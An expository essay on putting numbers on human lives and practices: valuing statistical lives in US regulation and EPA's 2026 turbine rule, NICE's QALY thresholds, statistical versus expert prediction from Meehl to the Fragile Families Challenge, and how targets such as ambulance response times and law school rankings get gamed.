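Ackerman and Heinzerling set out the case against pricing in *Priceless* (2004). One of their objections is that what people will pay to avoid a risk depends on how much money they have. To remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, someone earning $20,000 a year might pay $40, while someone earning $200,000 might pay $400. Multiplying each payment by 100,000 values their lives at $4 million and $40 million, and an agency that used those figures would favour putting incinerators in poor neighbourhoods.

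American agencies avoid this by using a national average, but the problem returns when economists compare countries. In 1995, economists writing for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at ten or more times a death in a poor one, and poor countries protested.

Sunstein replies that an average price can also hurt the poor. If everyone's water bill rises by $100 to remove the risk, the woman who would have paid $40 pays $60 more than she was willing to, money she might have preferred to spend on food. If a factory's owners pay instead, she gains, and using her own low price could deny her that protection.

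Another remedy is to give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. *Circular A-4* (2023), draft guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, proposed letting agencies do this. The weight is the ratio of the median income to the person's income, raised to the power of 1.4. A dollar for someone on half the median income counts as about $2.64, and a dollar for someone on twice the median counts as about 38 cents.

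Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, called these weights the most problematic part of the guidance. He wanted analysts to keep testing for efficiency, meaning whether the winners gain more than the losers lose. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine reviewers also thought the changes on distribution were unwise. The White House adopted the guidance anyway in November 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

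Viscusi's efficiency test is less neutral than it sounds. If a person on half the median income would pay half as much for safety, valuing her risk at the national average already gives her twice the weight that her own willingness to pay would. Agencies have done this for decades without calling it redistribution. The draft's weights would have made this judgement explicit, but an analyst who applied them on top of the average value would have adjusted for her low income twice.

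### Rights and purchases

The political scientist Steven Kelman argued in 1981 that an act can be wrong even if its benefits exceed its costs. If people have a right not to be poisoned, a polluter can't justify poisoning them by showing that they would have paid very little to prevent it. If clean air is already theirs, the question should be how much money they would accept to give it up. People usually name a much larger sum when asked this way, and some refuse to name any.

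Defenders of pricing answer that nobody can have a right against every risk, since every car and stove imposes some risk on other people. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Kelman could agree and still deny that adding up dollars is the right way to decide.

American law partly supports his position. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits on the most common pollutants, strict enough to protect health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. But the right to clean air doesn't determine how strict the limits should be. As Hubbell and Krupnick point out, researchers find harm even below the limit for fine particles, so the choice of an adequate margin is a policy decision.

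Kelman also thought that putting a price on something devalues it. The experiments on taboo trade-offs suggest that many people feel this way, which is a reason for officials to explain the figure carefully. It is a weaker reason to have no figure, because avoiding one does not help a family whose child dies for lack of a cheap safety rule.

Ackerman and Heinzerling's most practical objection is that anything without a price tends to be left out of the decision. In 2005 they and Rachel Massey argued that a cost-benefit analysis of leaded petrol in the early 1970s, when the government first moved against it, would probably have favoured keeping the lead, because researchers could not yet quantify much of the harm. Sunstein's side can point to 1985, when an EPA analysis found that the benefits of removing lead far exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration cut the permitted amount by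 about 90 per cent. By then analysts could quantify more of the harm that lead had already been causing in 1973.

### How EPA stopped pricing clean air

In January 2026, the EPA stopped counting a large benefit of reducing ozone and fine particles (those small enough to get deep into the lungs) in its calculations. Hubbell and Krupnick write that preventing deaths from these two pollutants had accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades.

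The change came with a rule on new gas turbines, which generate electricity and emit nitrogen oxides that help form both pollutants. In November 2024 EPA had proposed that many new turbines use equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust with ammonia. Its analysts valued the health benefits at $107 million to $505 million, according to a later petition to EPA from the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups (2026). *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) gives a top figure of $670 million.

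The final rule, released on 12 January 2026, set limits based on this equipment only for large, heavily used turbines. It also loosened the limit for some large, efficient turbines that run less often. The final rule would cut emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the proposal, and might raise them slightly in earlier years.

In its analysis of the final rule, EPA (2026) estimated the costs in dollars. Companies would spend $19.4 million to meet the tighter limits and save $53 million to $106 million where the limit was looser, for a net saving of $34 million to $87 million. For health, EPA described the illnesses that the pollutants cause and estimated the change in emissions, but gave no number of deaths or illnesses and no dollar value.

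EPA gave uncertainty as its reason, writing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It was unsure how much harm the pollutants do at today's lower levels, and it particularly distrusted multiplying each ton of emissions by a national average value. It said it would resume pricing once it was "confident enough in the modeling", but gave no date. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that, according to an internal email, the same language would accompany all proposals from EPA's air office.

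EPA fairly points out that a national average hides local differences, since a ton of nitrogen oxides does more harm when released upwind of a city than in a desert. But Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had been publishing ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that its outside scientific advisers had repeatedly approved the methods. They add that expert reviews support counting harm from fine particles even at low levels, and that some studies find the risk rises faster at those levels.

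Robinson answers that "uncertainty does not equal zero". An official learns more from a range of $500 million to $1 billion than from a blank. Her example is the tighter national limit on fine particles that EPA adopted in 2024. EPA expected it to cost about $590 million in 2032 and bring more than $22 billion in benefits. EPA's press release at the time put the benefits at up to $46 billion. The two benefit figures differ by a factor of two, but even the lower one would have to be about 37 times too high for the limit to cost more than it was worth.

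EPA's press secretary defended the change as Kelman might have, saying that dollars and cents do not define the worth of clean air. But EPA had dropped the count of deaths along with the price. Kelman, Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted officials to weigh lives without converting them into money, which would require knowing roughly how many lives were at stake.

### What the blank concealed

EPA treated some uncertain figures differently from others. Its estimate of the savings from the looser limit depends on how many of the efficient turbines companies will build, how often they will run and what gas will cost. EPA assumed a gas price and counted the fuel saved over each turbine's 30-year life, but it estimated the extra pollution only up to 2032.

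A rough calculation makes the two comparable. Dividing the petition's range of $107 million to $505 million by the roughly 8,800 tons the proposal would have cut by 2032 gives between $12,000 and $57,000 a ton. The table applies those values to the efficient turbines built in an average year, using EPA's lower construction estimate and discounting future amounts at 3 per cent a year.

| Effect of the looser limit | Value over 30 years |
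|---|---|
| Extra cost of building the turbines | $3.9 million |
| Fuel saved | $14.3 million |
| 47 extra tons of nitrogen oxides a year | Blank in EPA's analysis; $11 million to $53 million at the 2024 values |

By EPA's figures, the looser limit saves $10.4 million. Counting the harm from the added pollution roughly cancels that saving at the low end of the range of harm estimates, and at the high end the harm is about five times the saving. This calculation shows that the missing figure could have changed the answer, but it can't show that the looser limit was a mistake, because it relies on the average value per ton that EPA now distrusts. Leaving the figure out had the same effect on the total as entering zero, though EPA never claimed the harm was zero.

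The environmental groups asked EPA in March to reconsider the rule. They argue that an agency may not include precise costs in an analysis while leaving out the benefits, and cite an earlier case in which a court found that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". The groups may find it hard to win with this argument. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, says in remarks reposted by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that EPA has to consider both costs and benefits but that there is no enforceable rule on how to do so.

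EPA then made much larger decisions, ending greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February and most of those for power plants in September. Health and environmental groups sued over the power plant repeal within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future in November, estimates that these repeals and another that EPA has proposed for vehicles would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 through ozone and fine particles. It also estimates that the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone would be more than double the savings EPA projected. Hubbell, one of the researchers, used to lead EPA's work on such estimates, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the new policy, but EPA has not offered its own count of deaths.

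The 2024 limit on fine particles has lasted better. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026), citing a Harvard tracker, reports that a federal appeals court upheld it in June. Because EPA must set that limit without considering cost, the legal case for it does not weaken if the agency stops putting a dollar value on preventing a death. Protections that depend on comparing costs and benefits are more vulnerable, since an agency can weaken them by not putting a value on the benefits.

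### England's price for a healthy year

In England the best-known price is for a year of healthy life, measured as a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to buy, and compares a new drug's extra cost with the QALYs it adds. If a drug costs £16,000 more than the existing treatment and gives patients half a QALY more, it costs £32,000 per QALY. For more than twenty years NICE usually recommended drugs that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and needed stronger reasons to recommend a drug as its cost approached £30,000.

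In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise this range to £25,000 to £35,000, starting in April 2026, so the £32,000 drug would now fall inside it. The increase was part of a deal with the United States over medicine prices and tariffs. NICE expected the increase to lead it to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year.

Putting a higher price on a healthy year may leave people less healthy. When an American agency raises the value of a statistical life, it can justify stricter rules, which companies and their customers pay for. But Britain's health service has a limited budget, so money for a new drug usually comes out of other care. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If they were right, when the service buys a drug at £35,000 per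 QALY, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one the drug provides. The estimate is uncertain, and drug companies dispute it. Whether or not it is right, politicians have an incentive to raise the threshold, because the patients who lose out are hard to identify, while those waiting for a new drug can appear on television.

NICE's price does not depend on a patient's income, which addresses one of Ackerman and Heinzerling's complaints, but disabled people object that QALYs count a year of their lives as less than a healthy person's. Suppose a drug gives someone with a muscle-wasting disease ten more years of life but does not restore any movement. If a year with the disease counts as 0.6 of a healthy year, the drug provides six QALYs, and at £30,000 each the health service would pay up to £180,000. It would pay up to £300,000 for a drug that gave ten healthy years to someone with a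 different illness, though the first patient may value her ten years just as much. The weights usually come from members of the public imagining a disability, and people who live with one often rate their lives higher than outsiders do.

NICE can reply that it judges treatments for a whole group of patients and doesn't pay less for a wheelchair user's antibiotics than for a runner's. Since 2022 it has also multiplied QALYs for people with the most severe illnesses by up to 1.7. At the maximum weight, the six QALYs in the example would count as 10.2. But the weight depends on how much health patients would lose without the new treatment, so it won't always make up the difference.

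The United States went further in 2010, when Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, from using QALY thresholds that value extending a disabled person's life less. An American research institute that reviews drug prices now also reports a measure that counts every added year equally, whatever the patient's disability. This removes the insult, but the measure ignores how well patients live during the added years. If a second drug gave people with the muscle disease the same ten years and also let them walk again, both drugs would get the same score for the added years, although the patients would plainly prefer the second.

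American agencies apply the same value of a statistical life to every death. This avoids the complaint that a disabled patient's life is counted for less, but it also means that the death of a man with a month to live counts the same as a child's.

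## Do statistical rules judge human cases better than experts do?

A single price for every death leaves out things that anyone who knew the dying person would notice. Officials face a similar problem when they decide whom to admit to a university or release on bail. They can apply a formula to a few recorded facts or ask an expert to read the whole case. Researchers can compare the two methods by checking what later happens to the people concerned, but they can't test the price of a life this way.

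### Meehl's question

The American psychologist Paul Meehl asked this question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A psychologist who has a patient's test scores and history can predict whether he will recover in two ways. She can judge the case herself, perhaps after talking to colleagues, which Meehl called the clinical method. Or she can put the facts into an equation and accept the answer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls this the mechanical method. The two methods differ in how the facts are combined, not in how they are collected, so even an interviewer's impression can go into an equation if she records it as a number.

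Meehl had about twenty comparisons in 1954. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced clinicians were no more accurate than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse relative to mechanical methods when they had interview material. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies in mental health, also found statistical methods modestly more accurate.

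Defenders of formulas sometimes make the results sound more one-sided than they are. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl says that clinicians won no more than 5 per cent of the comparisons, but doesn't mention there how many were ties. A tie still favours the formula, though, because a formula costs much less than a clinician. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve", though they admit that finding the formula takes some expertise.

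### Why crude formulas do well

Statisticians usually use past cases to work out how much weight a formula should give each fact. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula can do well even if it gives every fact the same weight.

One applicant to a graduate school has a test score of 750 and average grades of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. A formula that weights scores and grades equally has to put them in comparable units. If applicants typically differ by 50 points on the test and by 0.25 in grades, the first applicant is 1.4 typical differences ahead on the test and 1.6 behind on grades, so the formula ranks the second slightly higher.

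The table gives three of Dawes's comparisons. Each figure is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they had a perfect linear relationship with the outcomes.

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights estimated from other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
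| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The Oregon study is the most famous of the three and the least reliable. Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later results for only 23 students. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also rejected the applicants it liked least, so nobody knows how they would have done. The other two studies are better evidence. None of the 80 judges in the Illinois study beat equal weights, though they were graduate students themselves. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat them.

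Equal weights work partly because the exact weights matter less than one would expect. Suppose two facts, *X* and *Y*, are on comparable scales and uncorrelated. One formula uses *X* + 2*Y* and another uses 2*X* + *Y*. The formulas give more weight to different facts, yet their results have a correlation of 0.8. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the results rises to about 0.93. Weights estimated from a set of cases also reflect chance patterns in that set. Dawes thought estimated weights would reliably beat equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact.

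People also apply their own principles inconsistently. Researchers built formulas that imitated the habits of individual Illinois judges, and each formula predicted better than the judge it imitated. But Dawes and a colleague found that formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against a person, did about as well as the imitations. The imitations' success therefore may not mean that the judges had sound principles and applied them badly.

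Experts were still needed to choose the facts that went into a formula, even when they were poor at combining those facts themselves. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

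### The man with the broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a psychologist knows he has just broken his leg, she should ignore the formula. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and that a broken leg almost guarantees he will stay at home. Meehl thought that psychologists rarely know anything so decisive about a patient.

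An expert who sees too many exceptions to a formula ("broken legs") does harm. Suppose the formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 70 cases out of 100, and she reverses 20 of its answers at random. On average, she will correct 6 mistakes and spoil 14 right answers, which leaves 62 right. To improve on the formula, she has to pick cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, when its overall error rate is only 30 per cent.

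### The Fragile Families Challenge

A formula may predict better than an expert and still predict poorly. Even a correlation of 0.48, the best in the Oregon row, accounts for only 23 per cent of the variation in the students' ratings. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised a competition to find out whether more facts and modern methods would do much better, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

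The organisers used a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken job training. The organisers gave competitors the answers for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose answers they had not seen.

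The score, called R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everybody the average. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. A simple model with four predictors did almost as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, taken when the child was nine.

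A forecast can be useful despite a low score, especially when the event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing R² across the Challenge's yes-or-no outcomes, because some were much rarer than others. About 6 per cent of the families had been evicted. Suppose a model divides families into two equal groups, one with a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other with a 10 per cent risk. Its R² would be only about 0.03, but a city that could afford to help half the families would reach five-sixths of those heading for eviction. If a landlord used the same model to turn away the riskier half, nine in ten of the families turned away would not have been evicted.

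The Challenge did not test whether social workers who knew the families could have predicted better, so it is no evidence for expert judgement. Its results are more embarrassing for social scientists, who had published over 750 articles using these data. Sara McLanahan, the sociologist who had led the study of the families, told Princeton SPIA (2020), her university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories were missing important variables.

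### Asking the families

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They chose many children whose grades had been far above or below the prediction of the Challenge's best model, and some whose grades had been close to it. The person leading each interview knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction.

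| Child | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the family described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took his online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents took her and her mother in |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

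The prediction for each child failed for a different reason. Charles moved to the basement years after the last survey the model could use. Lola's helpers were there before then, but the survey had not covered them properly. Hennessey said in the survey at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the worst answer available, so the model treated her like every other child who had chosen it.

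The researchers then fitted these stories into a general account of error. Imagine all the children who have exactly the same recorded facts *X*. Their grades *Y* will still differ, and the best prediction for any of them is the group's average. A model's prediction *f*(*X*) may also miss that average. The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²]

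For example, if two children with identical records have grades of 2.0 and 3.0, and the model predicts 2.7 for both, the average squared error is 0.29. Of this, 0.25 comes from the difference between the children and 0.04 from the model predicting 2.7 instead of their average, 2.5. Better methods can reduce only the 0.04. Reducing the 0.25 requires more facts about each child, but every added fact makes the averages harder to learn. Even with 1,000 variables, a model that lets each pair interact has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the competitors had about 2,100 children to learn from.

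The interviewers needed the predictions to know which lives were surprising, and the statisticians, who knew how large the errors were, needed the interviews to learn what had happened to Charles. But the interviews have a weakness that the predictions lack, because the families knew how things had turned out, and almost any bad result seems to make sense afterwards. Other children may have had a neighbour like Lola's and failed at school anyway. Passing Weber's second test would require counting how often such help goes with better grades.

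The interviews also gave little support to the idea that someone who knew these children well could have foreseen their lives. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood and two employed parents. After she turned nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. An expert can sometimes improve on a statistical rule by noticing an unusual fact that the rule omits, but her father's death had not happened yet, so a psychologist who had met her at nine would have missed it too.

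### Newer attempts

The six outcomes chosen for the Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median gain in R² over a formula with a single predictor was 0.01. Even for height, a formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine nearly matched the best model.

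Dutch data allowed a test with far more people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. Some used government records on about six million residents, and others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. The best survey model found 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of those it picked out did have one. The best model using government records found 64 per cent, but only 55 per cent of its picks were right. Births were more common in the survey group, which makes the survey model look better, but the records model still did no better when the researchers tested both on the same people.

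The survey's main advantage was that it asked whether people intended to have a child, and when. A formula using that answer alone predicted better than most of the survey models. Philosophers who want to interpret social life before counting it could take some encouragement from this, since one question about people's intentions was more useful for prediction than decades of records about their lives. But the intentions were still measured by a survey, and a formula that combined the answer with other facts predicted better than the answer alone.

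Sivak and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the remaining error was luck. They simulated couples whose age and intentions were fully known, leaving only chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. On a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the best possible survey model would score between 0.86 and 0.94, while the winner scored 0.76. On these assumptions, McLanahan was right to suspect both luck and missing information. The simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as whether a couple stays together, so the best possible score is probably lower.

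The best evidence that newer methods help comes from Germany. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people, written out as lists of events. Given part of a life, the model predicted the next kind of event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, against 58.2 per cent for the best older method. It improved much more on timing, getting both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, against 15.0 per cent. But the task is easier than the Challenge's, because some events follow almost automatically, such as the end of military service after its start. In the 2024 Dutch competition, a language model did slightly worse than an older method. Later models may do better, but they would need advance information about events like the death of Bella's father.

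### Who chooses what to predict

All these researchers had to choose what to predict before they could score anyone. Dawes used professors' ratings because they were available and affected students' careers. He would rather have predicted whether students found professional fulfilment, but nobody had defined that precisely, and nobody could wait twenty years to find out. If the professors underrated women, a formula that predicted their ratings perfectly would underrate them too.

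Dawes also thought formulas were fairer. He once overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview, and ask how it could tell what she was like. He answered that it couldn't, and that an interview would not have helped. If a committee admits someone with low scores because it noticed a special talent, it also rejects someone with higher scores whose talents it never looked for. His reply is strong if she wanted a more accurate decision, but weaker if she thought she was owed a hearing, since people can value the chance to speak for themselves even when it doesn't change the result.

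His example from Denver shows how a formula can help when people disagree about aims. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Policymakers told two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, that three things mattered in a bullet: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council adopted it.

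The new bullet was better than the old one on every count, so the council could prefer it without using any weights. But for eight of the bullets, no alternative had both more stopping power and less harm, and to choose among those eight, somebody had to decide how much an officer's safety matters compared with an injury. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were also closely correlated, so weighting the three ratings equally in practice gave about two-thirds of the score to avoiding harm. In Oregon, Dawes could check equal weights against the ratings students later received, but the Denver council had no such check, because no later event could show how much an injury ought to count.

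## What happens to a practice once it is scored

Meehl's comparisons of formulas and experts do not show how people respond once they know which facts a formula uses. If a university admits students by test score, applicants will study for the test, and their schools may teach little else. The Mathematical Tripos, the Cambridge degree examination that Snow used as an example, had a similar effect.

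Until 1909 Cambridge published the results of the Mathematical Tripos, its undergraduate mathematics examination, in order of merit. The student at the top was the Senior Wrangler, and in most colleges whoever came first or second automatically became a Fellow. Students such as Bertrand Russell and John Maynard Keynes trained for the examination for two or three years, and a coaching industry grew up around it. When reformers wanted to abolish the ranking, its defenders called it the only fair and objective test of merit. By Snow's account, the young mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood said the Tripos had killed serious mathematics in England "stone dead for a hundred years".

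That was an exaggeration. Arthur Cayley, Senior Wrangler in 1842, became one of Europe's leading pure mathematicians, and the physicists Kelvin and Maxwell both came second in their years. But the examination rewarded speed at intricate set problems, and English mathematicians fell behind the French and Germans in analysis, the rigorous study of limits and functions. Hardy and Littlewood did much to close that gap, though they had taken the ranked examination themselves.

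### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed as a general law that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, arguing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

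Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week with a class. An hour on the subject raises the class's exam result by one mark, while an hour on exam technique raises it by two but teaches nothing else. If nobody rewards marks, she spends all ten hours on the subject, and the ten extra marks are a fair sign of what the class has learned. If her pay depends on marks, she switches to technique, and the class gains twenty marks but learns no more of the subject. If an hour of technique were worth only half a mark, though, she would keep teaching the subject and the reward would do no harm. Both laws therefore describe a tendency, and how much harm a target does depends on whether people can raise the number more easily without doing the work it stands for.

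Once a practice is scored, people may game the number by improving it without improving what it measures, neglect whatever has no number, or come to want the number for its own sake. These can happen separately. For example, a manager may falsify waiting times and still care about her patients, while another may report them honestly but no longer think about anything else.

### Eight minutes

English ambulance services provide the best-known evidence of gaming. They had to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. From 2001 to 2005 the government published star ratings for health organisations. These ratings depended on targets like this one, and managers of the worst performers risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe the system as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare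 it to Soviet planning.

In some ambulance services, a graph of response times had a spike just before eight minutes and a sharp drop just after. If crews had simply driven faster, the graph would still have been fairly smooth. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of services had altered times that were slightly over eight minutes. Services also started the clock at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under a tenth to over a half.

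A service could meet the target without falsifying anything. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the clock stopped when any vehicle arrived, even a motorbike. One in four patients who needed to go to hospital then had a second, unrecorded wait for a vehicle that could take them there. The cut-off was also a problem because it treated a nine-minute response and a forty-minute response as equal failures. In 2017 England adopted a new target for the most urgent calls, based on an average of seven minutes, so that every minute saved would count.

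### Features without a number

Experiments suggest that people neglect what has no number even when they have nothing to gain by it. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with about 23,000 participants. People chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly picked which feature to show as a number and showed the other in words, letters, symbols or a partly filled bar. The table gives the percentage who chose the option described.

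| Option | Its strong point shown as a number | Its weak point shown as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Intern better at management but worse at calculus | 83.8 | 68.9 |
| Employee likelier to advance but likelier to leave | 44.2 | 21.8 |
| Worker better at a maths game but worse at an angles game | 66.5 | 54.5 |
| Charity with better finances but a worse culture (in person) | 56.7 | 41.4 |
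| The same charity (national sample) | 56.0 | 25.9 |

The choices of worker and charity involved real money. Participants earned a bonus that depended on how well the worker they hired did in a trivia quiz. Maths scores predicted quiz performance better than angles scores did, and participants earned about 6 per cent less when the angles score was the one given as a number.

Participants choosing an employee had enough information, because a key translated the words into numbers ("almost certain" meant 95 per cent). When both features appeared as numbers, 27.9 per cent chose the employee more likely to advance, compared with 32.7 per cent when both appeared in words. Putting only one feature into numbers shifted people's choices away from what they otherwise preferred.

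Chang and colleagues think this happens because numbers are easy to compare. When they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward fractions such as 51/68, people no longer favoured the feature given as a number, and if anything leaned slightly the other way. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to this effect, but actual skill with numbers made no difference.

The experiments do not show that putting something in numbers changes what people care about. In a choice between restaurants, about three-quarters of participants said cost mattered more than travel time, whichever of the two they saw as a number. But the bias could easily affect an official who reads a cost-benefit analysis with costs in dollars and illnesses in words, as in EPA's rule on gas turbines.

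The magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools in 1987. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects for their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), using more than 200 interviews and online discussions among applicants. The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen summarises their findings in *Value Capture* (2024). Schools had previously pursued different aims, such as legal research, corporate work or serving local minority communities. The ranking depended most on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. Schools that put their energy into aims the ranking neglected fell in it, then lost applicants and donations, and most eventually gave up their distinctive missions.

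Law schools also gamed the ranking. Some put students with low test scores into part-time courses, which the ranking did not count, or hired their own graduates temporarily to count them as employed. In 2011 the University of Illinois admitted that its law school had published false test scores and grades for several years.

The evidence that the ranking changed schools' missions is weaker than the evidence that schools gamed it. The ranking covered the whole country, so there were no unranked schools to compare against, and staff may remember the years before it as more idealistic than they were. The ranking also gave applicants from families without lawyers information that better-connected applicants already had.

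### Coming to want the number

According to Espeland and Sauder, most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself, not only about what it could do for them. Nguyen calls this value capture. An institution offers a person a simpler version of her rich or still unformed values, usually a number, and she comes to base her decisions on it. He describes two friends of a relative who spent a European holiday turning down operas and cancelling dinners because they hadn't yet walked enough steps for their Fitbits. He doubts they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

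A person can use a number without value capture. Someone who counts her steps to get healthier, and stops when her knees hurt, still puts her health ahead of the count. Responding to an incentive is also different from value capture, as when an activist attends a prestigious law school because it will help her change immigration law. Value capture can occur even when a person describes her values as she always has. An academic may say he cares about truth but judge each article he writes by how often others cite it.

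Nguyen grants that people often choose value capture because a score motivates them, and he doesn't think it is always wrong. But he objects that institutions design their measures to work for everybody, so the measures are unlikely to suit anyone in particular. When he took up rock climbing, he pursued harder and harder climbs, as the sport's grading system encourages, and became miserable. He was happy again once he began choosing moderate climbs and trying to do them gracefully. A person who adopts a ready-made goal and never adjusts it can't find out that a different goal would suit them better.

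Value capture is harder to establish than gaming. An applicant who picks the highest-ranked school may be thinking of employers, who read the ranking too. To know whether she wants the rank for its own sake, we would have to know what she would choose if nobody else could see the ranking. Nguyen also cites governments that became eager to climb the Human Development Index although they got no reward for it. But Haq designed the index to catch politicians' attention, so a government that builds schools to improve its score is doing what he wanted.

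In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores are so enjoyable in games and so deadening at work. Points in a game are as crude as any official statistic, but he distinguishes the goal of a game from its purpose. At an evening of cards, the goal is to win but the purpose is to have fun, so a player who loses can still have had the evening she wanted. Players can also change the rules or play something else, whereas a student cannot opt out of her grade average, as Nguyen points out in *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast about the book.

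In 2022, the law schools at Yale, Harvard and several other universities stopped sending data to *US News*. The magazine kept ranking them using public information, but it also changed its formula to address some of their complaints.

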